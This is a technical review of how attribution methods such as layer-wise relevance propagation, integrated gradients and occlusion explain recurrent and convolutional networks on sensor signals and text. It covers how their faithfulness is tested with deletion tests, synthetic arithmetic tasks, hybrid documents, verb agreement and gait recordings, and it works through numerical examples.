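# Explaining recurrent and convolutional networks on sensor data and text: how explanations are tested and what is missing

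## Recurrent and convolutional networks and the ways to explain them

Recurrent and convolutional neural networks turn a sequence, such as a sensor signal or a sentence, into a prediction, using a rule learned from labelled examples. Suppose such a network reads two seconds of accelerometer data from a phone and predicts "walking". An explanation method then adds a coloured strip under the signal, with darker shading where a moment counted more towards that prediction. The dark patches line up with the jolts of a foot hitting the ground, which seems right because a person would look for the same jolts. But the network may have used something else, such as the angle at which the phone hangs in a pocket, in which case the strip is wrong. Looking plausible is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is correct.

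Each colour represents a number that gives the contribution of one part of the input to a prediction. Together, the numbers for that prediction form an attribution. How the network handles its input partly determines how hard it is to get these numbers right.

### How the networks read a sequence

Sensor data reach the network as a grid. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, define a time series as a number of time steps by a number of channels, where each channel is one of the signals recorded together. An accelerometer measures along three axes, so two seconds at 50 readings per second make a grid of 100 by 3, or 300 numbers. Text takes the same shape once each word is replaced by a learned vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Unlike the accelerometer's three axes, the columns of the text grid rarely have a meaning people can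 name, so researchers usually add up the attributions along each row to get one number per word.

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network: it goes through the grid one row at a time and carries a memory, the cell state, from each row to the next. Three gates control that memory. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step, from the current row and its own previous output, and it acts by multiplication:

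new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × candidate

The candidate is the new content that the network derives from the current row. With an old cell state of 0.8, a forget gate of 0.9, a candidate of 0.4 and an input gate of 0.5, the new cell state is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.92. The output gate then multiplies a squashed copy of the cell state to give that step's output. Real networks run many such cells in parallel. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard design with eight variants in 5,400 training runs. No variant was significantly better, and the forget gate and the squashing function at the output were the most critical parts.

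The multiplications make credit hard to assign. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, about half a percent of a memory remains after 50 steps; at 0.99, about 60 percent does. How much an early input counts therefore depends on everything that came after it. There is also no natural way to split a product between its factors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with a function that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the point of comparison is (0, 0), a standard attribution method gives each input half of the credit. If it is (1, 0), the same method gives all of the credit to the second input. Both attributions are valid because each explains the prediction relative to a different point of comparison.

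A one-dimensional convolutional network, or CNN, slides a kernel, a short row of learned weights, over the signal and carries no memory from one step to the next. In the general form given by Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023) in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, the network multiplies the weights by the readings underneath, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple function. That function often sets negative values to zero. A kernel with the weights −1, 0 and 1 gives −2 + 0 + 7 = 5 on the readings 2, 3, 7 and gives 0 on a flat stretch, so it responds to rises. Sliding it along the whole window produces a feature map, a new signal that is high wherever the pattern occurs. Each layer has many kernels, later layers slide theirs over the feature maps of earlier ones, and the network often averages each final map over time before computing its output. If the signal has several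 channels, a kernel can cover all of them at once. On text, it covers a few neighbouring words.

### What an explanation contains

An attribution explains the output for one window or sentence, whereas other explanations describe what part of a network has learned across inputs. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020) reviews studies that searched real data for the inputs that activate a chosen unit most strongly. In recurrent networks that process text character by character, some cells tracked passages inside quotation marks. In a network trained on drivers' GPS traces, particular neurons responded to turning, changes of speed and probable GPS failures. Researchers can also generate such an input with activation maximisation, which adjusts an input step by step to make a neuron's activation or a class score as high as possible. The result may show what input the network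 generally associates with walking, but not why it classified a particular two-second window as walking. Shickel and Rashidi add that a single neuron may mean little, since groups of neurons can carry the meaning in the higher layers.

Attribution methods differ mainly in how they use the network to compute importance scores. Gradient saliency takes the least computation. It measures how steeply the output score would change if each input number changed a little. Once the output score has levelled off, this slope can be close to zero even for an input that matters a great deal. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by moving in small steps from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the real input, multiplying the slope at each step by the distance covered, and adding up the results. Grad-CAM, which needs a convolutional layer, uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last such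 layer and adds them up into one coarse strip of importance scores along the input.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, to the inputs, keeping the total constant. DeepLIFT also works backward, but it distributes the difference between the output on the real input and the output on a reference input.

SHAP and LIME measure how a network's output changes when parts of the input are missing. Neither needs access to the network's internals, though some versions of SHAP use them to save time. SHAP estimates Shapley values, the average change in the output when an input part is added to others. An exact calculation must cover every combination of parts, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 parts, and the accelerometer window has 300. SHAP therefore approximates the values. LIME runs the network on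 many altered copies of the input, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, with more weight on the copies closest to the original, and reports that model's coefficients. Theissler and colleagues point out that both methods treat input parts as independent. This assumption suits sensor signals poorly because neighbouring readings depend on each other.

These methods often explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. They trace much of the disagreement to different choices of baseline and different notions of a missing input, so it does not prove that any one method is broken. But a reader shown a coloured strip without a stated baseline can't be sure what importance is being measured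 against.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation has to make sense to a person and reflect the model. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, name these as the two broad criteria for any explanation system. They are usually called plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks, and faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the network computes.

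An explanation can convince people and still be completely unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it. They suggest that this may be the worst case, since the judge will act on the explanation. In their second example, a text classifier's explanations highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation warns them off the wrong predictions, but none of the highlights reflect how the classifier reached its predictions. User approval and better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

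Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a careful expert cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because a person who already knew how the model reasons would not need the explanation. The expert can only compare it with his or her own way of solving the task. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must lose something, and the useful question is how much.

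The plausibility of an explanation is easier to judge for images and text than for signals. In an example from Theissler and colleagues, a network recognises a rooster and the explanation marks the comb, which anybody can follow. A highlighted "terrible" in a bad review is just as easy to follow. People are familiar with sound and motion but are not used to seeing them drawn as a curve, as Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) observe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*. They expect judgement by eye to be less useful for signals than for images or text.

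Explanations that highlight single inputs are harder to interpret for sensor data than for text, partly because a single reading, unlike a word, means nothing on its own. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cardiologist reading an electrocardiogram (ECG), who looks at named waves that each span many readings. An explanation that marks reading number 137 as important shows the cardiologist where to look but not what the reading means. In a study that Theissler and colleagues review, two doctors similarly found the highlighted parts of ECG recordings medically meaningless because the method had not marked any complete interval. They accepted about half of the explanations on a second dataset.

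An attribution over time points can be faithful to the network and still tell the reader very little. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a small CNN by hand so that they knew exactly how it worked. It separated waves of about 1 cycle per second from waves of about 4, using one kernel that lets only slow waves through and one that lets only fast waves through. Integrated gradients over the time points marked moments at regular intervals, and a reader would not guess the rule from them. When the researchers computed the same kind of attribution over frequencies, it fell on the 1-cycle component for the slow wave and on the 4-cycle component for the fast one.

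Explanations can mislead on text too. A reader who sees "terrible" highlighted in red will quickly accept the explanation because they know what the word means, but the network may have relied on the length of the review.

### Four tests on a signal of four points

Researchers test explanations in four main ways: they ask an expert, delete the inputs the explanation ranks highest, compare the explanation with a known answer, or check that it is consistent. A toy signal with readings of 2, 9, 3 and 4 at points 1 to 4 can illustrate all four tests. The "network" adds the reading at point 1 to three times the reading at point 4, so its score is 2 + 12 = 14. Explanation A marks point 2, which has the highest reading, and explanation B marks point 4.

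Expert inspection means showing the explanations to someone who knows the data. It measures plausibility. For example, an expert who sees a curve with one tall peak might prefer an explanation that highlights the peak, even though the network ignores it. Researchers also often show only examples that they picked themselves. Theissler and colleagues warn that such visual checks can lead to faulty conclusions and want a quantitative test alongside them.

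A deletion test replaces the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction worsens. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) states the underlying assumption that changing important time points should alter the prediction strongly, while changing irrelevant ones should hardly affect it. A drop means little by itself, because replacing any input may worsen the prediction. A random control therefore repeats the test on randomly chosen points. With four points, the control is the average over all of them.

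| Point replaced | Score with 0 in its place | Drop | Score with the mean, 4.5, in its place | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 16.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 (explanation A) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 4 (explanation B) | 2 | 12 | 15.5 | −1.5 |
| Random control | 10.5 | 3.5 | 15 | −1 |

With zero as the replacement value, the test correctly ranks explanation B above A. B causes a drop of 12, compared with 3.5 for the control, and A causes none. Using the mean of the signal instead reverses the ranking, so that B does worse than chance and A does better, although the network and the explanations are the same. This happens because point 4 lies close to the mean, so replacing it removes almost nothing and even raises the score a little.

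The toy example exaggerates a real difficulty. A blank space can roughly stand in for a missing word, but Menadjiev and colleagues note that a stretch of signal has no standard "off" state, and that researchers have used flat lines, noise and artificial signals with a similar frequency content. Zero isn't a safe choice either, because in many datasets it has its own meaning and can push an input into another class. On an accelerometer axis, for instance, zero can be an ordinary reading from a phone at rest.

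The third way is to compare the explanation with ground truth, meaning prior knowledge of which inputs carry the class information. For the toy example, we can calculate from the formula that point 4 supplies 12 of the 14 units, measured against zero. Real recordings have no such formula, so researchers generate synthetic signals and plant a pattern at a known place. They then know where the information is, but the network may have learned to use something else or only part of the pattern. If the explanation doesn't match the planted pattern, the explanation could be wrong, or the network could be using different inputs than intended. Kechris and colleagues list telling these errors apart among the main difficulties of the field. Their own hand-built CNN avoids this problem, but it is far simpler than any network that people use.

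Consistency checks need neither a replacement value nor a known answer. Equal inputs should get equal explanations, and similar inputs with similar predictions should get similar ones. LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP can fail even with equal inputs, because they draw random combinations and may return two different strips for the same window. In the toy example, lowering point 2 from 9 to 5 leaves the score at 14, so an explanation that then credits different points has failed. Researchers also compare explanations across networks. Two networks that compute the same function should get matching explanations, and replacing a network's learned weights with random ones should change its explanation. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency, failed the random-weight check on image classifiers because its pictures looked much the same after the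 weights were replaced.

Jacovi and Goldberg regard consistency as better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it, and the toy example supports this. Explanation A marks point 2 both before and after the change, since 5 is still the highest reading, so it passes the consistency test even though it is wrong about the network.

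## Relevance propagation in sentiment analysis with LSTMs

Sentiment analysis, the task of judging how positive or negative a text is, was an early test for explanations of LSTMs. It suits deletion tests because a researcher can remove a word from a review and close the gap without choosing a replacement value. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) extended layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to LSTMs on this task with a rule for the multiplications inside the network. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compared that rule with three alternative LRP rules and four other attribution methods. The four versions of LRP differ only in how they handle relevance at a gate, yet their scores range from near perfect to no better than chance.

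### Dividing relevance in a linear layer

LRP keeps the total relevance constant on its way back from the output score, so each unit must hand down as much as it received. This requirement leaves open how to divide the amount among the unit's inputs. In a linear layer the division is easy, because the layer adds things up:

z_j = Σ_i z_i w_ij + b_j

Here z_i is the value of input i, w_ij is the weight between input i and unit j, and b_j is a constant called the bias. Input i contributes the term z_i w_ij to the sum, so it receives the same share of the unit's relevance R_j as its term has in z_j. An input usually feeds several units and collects a share from each of them:

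R_i = Σ_j [z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j))] · R_j

This is the epsilon rule, named after the small positive number ε in the denominator.

Two inputs, 2 and 1, with weights 3 and −2 and no bias, give an output of 6 − 2 = 4. If the output's relevance is also 4 and ε is zero, the inputs receive relevance 6 and −2. The negative value means the second input counted against the class. With a bias of 1, the output and its relevance rise to 5. The inputs still receive 6 and −2, and the bias receives the remaining 1, which is not propagated further.

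The number ε matters when the terms nearly cancel. For example, terms of 6 and −5.99 give an output of 0.01. If this output has a relevance of 1, the inputs would receive 600 and −599 without ε. An ε of 0.001 reduces these values to about 545 and −545, and an ε of 0.2 reduces them to about 29 and −29. This damping also removes 9 percent of the relevance when ε is 0.001 and 95 percent when it is 0.2. Arras and colleagues used 0.001 for their sentiment network.

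Functions such as tanh, which squash a single number, pose no problem of division. LRP passes the relevance through them unchanged.

### Four rules for a gate

An LSTM also multiplies values at each of its three gates. The epsilon rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum, so it does not apply to these products. Arras and colleagues compared four ways to divide the relevance R between the gate and the value it multiplies, which they call the signal. The right-hand columns of the table show the results for a gate value of 0.9 and a relevance of 1.

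| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Gate and signal, if the signal is 0.5 | Gate and signal, if the signal is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | nothing | R | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| LRP-prop | R × gate / (gate + signal) | R × signal / (gate + signal) | 0.64 and 0.36 | 2.25 and −1.25 |
| LRP-abs | as LRP-prop, with absolute values | as LRP-prop, with absolute values | 0.64 and 0.36 | 0.64 and 0.36 |
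| LRP-half | R / 2 | R / 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Relevance that goes to a gate continues back to the current word and the network's previous output, because the network computes the gate from both. The choice of rule therefore changes which words receive the relevance.

LRP-prop treats the two factors as if the network had added them. A negative signal then gives one factor more than the total relevance, and a signal of −0.9 would make the denominator zero. Arras and colleagues had to raise ε to 0.2 to get stable numbers from this rule.

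The original case for LRP-all was that gates control the flow of information and are not themselves information. The book chapter *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) adds a mathematical argument. The argument starts from the nearest point at which the product of gate and signal is zero, and assigns relevance to whatever has to change to get from there to the actual values. A gate is the output of a sigmoid, which never reaches zero, so the product is zero only if the signal is. At the nearest such point the gate already has its actual value, so only the signal has to change and it receives all the relevance. The argument is exact if the signal passes through no squashing function, and approximate for a standard LSTM, where the signal passes through a tanh.

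The point of comparison is a choice here, as it was for the product of two inputs in the previous section, where measuring against (1, 0) gave all the credit to the second input. The mathematics shows that LRP-all is consistent with one reasonable point of comparison, but it can't show that this comparison picks out the words a network relies on.

In the LSTM cell from the previous section, the old state contributed 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the candidate 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to a new cell state of 0.92. If that state has a relevance of 0.92, LRP-all assigns 0.72 to the old state, 0.20 to the candidate and nothing to the gates. Repeating the step multiplies a word's relevance by every later forget gate, so relevance fades with distance, as the memory does. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents a separate attribution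 method based on much the same discounting.

### Occlusion and contextual decomposition

Two of the methods that Arras and colleagues compared with LRP had already been used to explain LSTMs on text. Occlusion replaces one word's vector with zeros, runs the network again and measures the change in either the class score or the class probability, depending on the version.

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced in *Beyond Word Importance*, works only on LSTMs in its original form. The user picks a word or phrase, and the method splits every cell state and every output of the network into two parts. One part comes from the phrase alone, while the other contains everything else, including interactions between the phrase and its surroundings. To keep the parts separate, the method must split functions such as tanh into a sum of contributions, and it does so by averaging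 over the orders in which the contributions could arrive. For two contributions y₁ and y₂, the share of y₁ is

½ [tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

The method then multiplies out the gates and sorts the resulting products into the two parts. The phrase's part of the final state gives the phrase's score.

Contextual decomposition gives phrases their own scores, which is an advantage over word-by-word methods. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, whereas the older methods that Murdoch and colleagues tried rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. As a numerical check, they compared word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simple model that ignores word order. The correlation was 0.76 on film reviews, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. Arras and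 colleagues reject this check with good reason, because an LSTM can take context into account and a faithful explanation of it may have to disagree with a model that ignores context.

Both methods are slow because they need a separate run of the network for every word. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass for the whole sentence, as does gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the slope of the score at that input.

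### An arithmetic test with a known answer

To get a task with a known answer, Arras and colleagues trained small LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a sequence. Each step of the sequence has two slots. At two randomly chosen steps, the first slot holds a number to add or subtract. At every other step, the second slot holds a random number that does not affect the result. If the two numbers are 0.9 and 0.6 and the task is subtraction, the output should be 0.3. The correct relevance is 0.9 for the first number, −0.6 for the second and zero everywhere else.

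For each task, the researchers trained 50 networks, each with a single memory cell and 17 adjustable weights, on sequences of 4 to 10 steps. They then tested the networks on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps, and the mean squared error stayed below 0.0001. To be this accurate on sequences longer than those they trained on, the networks must be using the two numbers, which removes much of the doubt about whether they learned the intended rule.

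The table shows the average correlation between the relevance and each of the two numbers. For subtraction, the correct correlations are 1 and −1. The last column shows the share of total absolute relevance assigned to the two steps that matter.

| Method | Addition: first and second number | Subtraction: first and second number | Subtraction: relevance on the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.99 and −0.99 | 99% |
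| Gradient times input | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.98 and −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.99 and −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 and 1.00 | −0.26 and −0.50 | 49% |
| LRP-half | 0.29 and 0.51 | 0.08 and −0.29 | 42% |
| LRP-abs | 0.07 and 0.12 | 0.01 and −0.23 | 15% |
| LRP-prop | 0.01 and 0.10 | 0.03 and −0.08 | 15% |

The three LRP rules that send relevance to the gates fail even at addition. Occlusion and contextual decomposition fail only at subtraction. A network can add by keeping a running total, but to subtract it has to distinguish the first number from the second, and it uses its gates for this.

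Arras and colleagues think that occlusion fails because it gives the network inputs unlike any it was trained on. Every training sequence contained two relevant numbers, and occlusion removes one of them. In a network trained to add, this only lowers the total. In a network trained to subtract, removing the first number could make the network treat the second as the first, so the change in output would have little to do with the removed number's value.

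For contextual decomposition, they suspect the problem is saturated gates, which are so close to 0 or 1 that further input hardly changes them. The method's formula for tanh shows how saturation could cause errors. If a word contributes 1 to the input and everything else contributes 3, removing the word lowers the result only from 0.999 to 0.995. But the formula gives the word 0.38, because it averages this tiny effect with the 0.76 the word would contribute on its own. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) likewise describes the method as an approximation that can't give a word's exact effect.

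The success of gradient times input on this task is limited evidence for the method, because subtraction is linear, and for a linear function the slope times the value is exactly the right answer. The task doesn't test how well the method works on a network whose output levels off. Arras and colleagues therefore treat the test as a minimum requirement, since a method can pass it and still be wrong about a more complex network.

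### When the gates carry the information

Because of its central assumption, LRP-all assigns no relevance to an input for any effect it has on the prediction by opening or closing a gate. In their book chapter, Arras and colleagues report that LRP-all does worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells, which suggests that larger networks also store the numbers in their gates.

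In a clearer case from the chapter, a player in a simple game moves left or right along a line to pick up a moneybag and then coins, which count only after the moneybag has been picked up. The researchers trained a simplified LSTM, without forget and output gates, to predict the final reward from the sequence of moves. The network stored the moneybag pickup in memory and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. LRP-all assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. LRP-prop and LRP-half, which had done badly at arithmetic, both assigned relevance to the moneybag.

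Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of several LSTMs by hand so that it was known exactly how they worked. Two of them detected whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. One kept counters in its cell state and the other moved between a fixed set of states, but they classified every string identically. Hao then deleted letters in order of relevance, recomputing the explanation each time, until no pair was left. The best possible method would have deleted 43 percent of the string on average, and random deletion removed 96 percent.

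On the network with counters, LRP with the LRP-all rule needed 64 percent, occlusion 62 percent and integrated gradients 48 percent. On the network with states, occlusion needed 53 percent, but LRP needed 96 percent and integrated gradients 95 percent, so neither of these two was clearly better than chance. On a third network, which predicted the next closing bracket in a string, only LRP reliably marked the right bracket, and the gradient methods returned only zeros. How well a method works can thus depend on how the network computes its answer, which a researcher with a trained network doesn't know.

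Hao also found a numerical problem with LRP. In a network that counts letters up and down, the cell state returns to zero when the counts are equal, and LRP then gave every letter a relevance of zero. This happened in 0.2 percent of the test strings when the gate values were 0.982 and in 99.8 percent when they were almost exactly 1.

### Removing words from film reviews

Arras and colleagues ran their deletion test on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews with five labels from very negative to very positive. Their network was a bidirectional LSTM, which combines one LSTM that processes the sentence forward with another that processes it backward. It chose the correct label for 46.3 percent of the test sentences.

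For the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, Arras and colleagues computed each word's relevance to the true label. If the network had classified a sentence correctly, they removed the one, two or three most relevant words, which should lower accuracy. If it had misclassified the sentence, they removed the least relevant words, which should raise accuracy because words with negative relevance are supposed to count as evidence against the true label. They scaled the results so that random removal scores 0 and removal guided by probability-based occlusion scores 100.

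| Method | Most relevant words removed (sentence classified correctly) | Least relevant words removed (sentence misclassified) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, change in score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
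| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |

Occlusion sets the top of the scale, at 100, because it works in nearly the same way as the test. It removes a word and records the change in probability, while the test removes words and records the change in accuracy. The score is therefore not evidence that occlusion is the most faithful method. On the subtraction task, occlusion put three quarters of its relevance in the wrong places, and a deletion test is poorly suited to detecting this because it also relies on how the network behaves when something is missing. LRP-all's score of 97 is more informative, because with a single backward pass it found words whose removal lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the words occlusion found by trying every one.

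LRP-all was much less successful at finding words that count against a label. Its score of 49 is still among the best apart from occlusion, but this is the more common case, because the network misclassified more than half of the test sentences. The scale doesn't show how large the changes in accuracy were, so readers can use the table to rank the methods but not to judge how much any of them explains.

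Replacing the words with zeros instead of deleting them gave similar results, so the results here seem less sensitive to the replacement value than those for the toy signal in the previous section. The book chapter repeats the experiment with up to five words removed, and LRP-all, occlusion and contextual decomposition again perform best.

Arras and colleagues then used LRP-all to study how the network handles negation, averaging the relevance over 213 two-word phrases, such as "never good", that the network had classified as negative. For the negative label, the negation received an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. Since LRP-all assigns no relevance to the gates, the negation must have acted at least partly through the signal and not only by closing a gate. In the misclassified sentence "it never fails to engage us", the explanation showed that the network had ignored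 "never", and the researchers suspect that the strong word "fails" outweighed it. They checked such interpretations by testing the network on shortened versions of the sentence. It classified "engages us" as positive and "never engages us" as negative, so it could react to "never" in a simpler context.

### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

Deleting words leaves broken sentences, and a network's output may change because the sentence is broken as well as because the word is missing. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) made this objection in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* and designed two tests that delete nothing. They also avoided using human judgement as the standard. For one of their networks, which sorted newsgroup posts by topic, LRP marked the surname "Kolstad" as evidence for electronics, but a human annotator had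 not marked it. The network had probably learned to use the name, since 11 of its 13 appearances in the collection were in electronics posts.

For the hybrid-document test, sentences from many documents were shuffled and joined ten at a time, and the network classified each mixture. For example, if the network predicted "electronics", the explanation scores a hit when the word it rates most relevant is in a sentence from an electronics post. This scoring method, called the pointing game, checks only where the highest relevance value falls.

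The agreement test uses Wikipedia sentences cut off before the verb, and the network predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the next verb should be singular because its subject is "link", so an explanation counts as a hit if "link" is the most relevant word. This test relies more on the network's memory, since other nouns can stand between the subject and the verb.

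Poerner and colleagues ran the hybrid-document test on four kinds of recurrent network and a CNN, and the agreement test only on the recurrent networks. The table gives the share of hits for some of the methods. LIMSSE, their variant of LIME, runs the network on random snippets of one to six words.

| Method | Hybrid newsgroup posts, LSTM | Hybrid newsgroup posts, CNN | Verb agreement, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
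| LRP-all | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion of single words | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Random word | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 0.66 |

LRP-all and DeepLIFT were the most consistent methods across tests and networks, partly because both use the same gate rule. Poerner and colleagues added this rule to DeepLIFT, which was not designed to handle multiplications. LIMSSE did best on hybrid documents but scored no better on the agreement test than always choosing the last word before the verb. Its snippets are too short to contain both a distant subject and the words around the verb.

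The CNN column shows why the choice of rule matters so much for LSTMs. The CNN has no gates and sets negative values to zero. On such a network, the epsilon rule with a vanishing ε gives the same numbers as gradient times input. The two methods therefore have the same score on the CNN, but their scores differ by 20 points on the LSTM.

Both tests rely on assumptions about the network to decide which answers are right. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history" the word "few" is a good sign of a plural verb, although the test counts it as a miss. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparisons between methods more than the scores. They also ran the hybrid-document test on restaurant and business reviews, but it separated the methods poorly there because, with only two labels, a word chosen at random already scored about 0.7.

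### The same tests on transformers

Text models today are mostly transformers, which don't carry a memory from word to word, so the LSTM results are largely outdated as a guide to explaining text models. But transformers also multiply computed values. They compute attention weights, which set how much each word's vector contributes to the representation of another word, and multiply the vectors by these weights. Explaining a transformer therefore raises the same problem of how to divide relevance between multiplied factors, and most of the same tests are used again.

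In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the agreement test for three families of language models, using about 29,000 examples from real text. They explained the difference between the model's scores for the singular and the plural verb. In their version of the pointing game, an explanation scores a hit if the subject is among the two most relevant tokens (words or pieces of words). Standard LRP for transformers treats the attention weights as constants, which amounts to LRP-all. AttnLRP, a newer variant, splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the vectors, as LRP-half does. ALTI-Logit, a different method, also breaks the score down into a sum.

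| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The equal split, which was useless on the LSTMs, gives the best result on Llama. On BERT it ties for best with the size of the gradient, and on GPT-2 it does slightly worse than standard LRP. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the results differ between model families, since their components are much alike. Gradient times input, one of the two methods that passed the subtraction test, is no better than chance on GPT-2. An attribution method's good result on one type of network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

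Hybrid documents are also still in use. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) joined segments from texts with different labels and measured how much of the positive relevance for each label fell in the matching segment. On a BERT model that sorts news by topic, a sampling version of Shapley values scored 83 and LIME scored 80. Gradient times input scored 45, below the 50 that attention weights get because they are the same for every label. In a deletion test, they masked between 10 and 90 percent of the tokens and recorded the average fall in the predicted probability. The fall was only 15 points for gradient times input, compared with 44 for the Shapley values and 45 for LIME.

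The pointing game is still common for images. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses it to score several variants of LRP and identifies a flaw in the scoring. LIME and one version of SHAP give every pixel in a region the same value, and the usual software counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest value lies on the object. Picking one of the tied pixels at random instead removed most of these two methods' advantage.

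Errors in the reference answers can affect results even more than the scoring method. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier version of the agreement test had treated the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even when it belonged to a different verb. On a measure based on the subject's rank, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small in that version and 0.81 with the correct subjects.

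## Relevance propagation in gait and brain recordings

Researchers can check a text classifier's relevance scores against grammar, or against documents they have joined together themselves. Recordings of the body have no such reference answers. Early studies that applied LRP to gait and brain signals instead judged the explanations by what specialists already know, such as what the ankle does late in a step and which part of the brain controls the hand. Later work shows when judging explanations this way fails.

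### Recognising people by their walk

*Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to identify a person from a single stride and used LRP to find what was characteristic of that person. The data came from 57 healthy adults, who each walked barefoot along a 10-metre path 20 times. Two plates in the floor measured the force under each foot in three directions. Ten infrared cameras tracked 62 markers on the body, from which the researchers computed joint angles. They converted every curve to 101 time points and rescaled it to lie between −1 and 1, so that channels with large values would not dominate. The forces of one stride form a grid of 101 time points by 6 force channels.

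The researchers applied the LRP rule for linear layers, without the stabilising ε, and always started from the score of the correct person. For subject 21, the highest relevance fell on the sideways force at about 10 percent of the stride, and for subject 28, it fell on the vertical force at about 90 percent. For subject 6, a network trained on joint angles gave high relevance to the extension of both ankles at the end of ground contact. A separate network trained on forces gave the highest relevance to the vertical force in the same phase.

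Horst and colleagues offered three observations as evidence that such patterns are real. In most models, relevance was high in similar parts of the stride for the same person. It was often similar for the left and right leg, although the models had no information about what the curves meant. It also varied little between a person's strides in the better models. The table gives this variation for the ground forces as the standard deviation of the relevance relative to its size.

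| Model | Strides assigned to the right person | Variation of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network | 95.4% | 4.31 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100.0% | 0.31 |
| Fully connected network, 64 neurons per layer | 88.3% | 1.31 |
| Fully connected network, 1,024 neurons per layer | 98.8% | 0.63 |
| CNN-A | 99.1% | 0.30 |
| CNN-C3 | 99.2% | 0.35 |

All three observations are consistency checks, which an unfaithful method can pass. One person's strides resemble each other, as do left and right steps, so a method that only marked the highest force would also give consistent results. The two linear models also show that low variation does not measure faithfulness. LRP is exact on a single linear layer, so both explanations are equally faithful, yet the relevance varied 14 times as much for one model as for the other. The difference must come from how each model learned its weights.

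Horst and colleagues also added noise to the test data, one randomly chosen reading after another, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Because the order was random, this experiment tests the network's robustness and not the explanation. It includes only the random control of a deletion test, not the run in which readings are changed in order of relevance.

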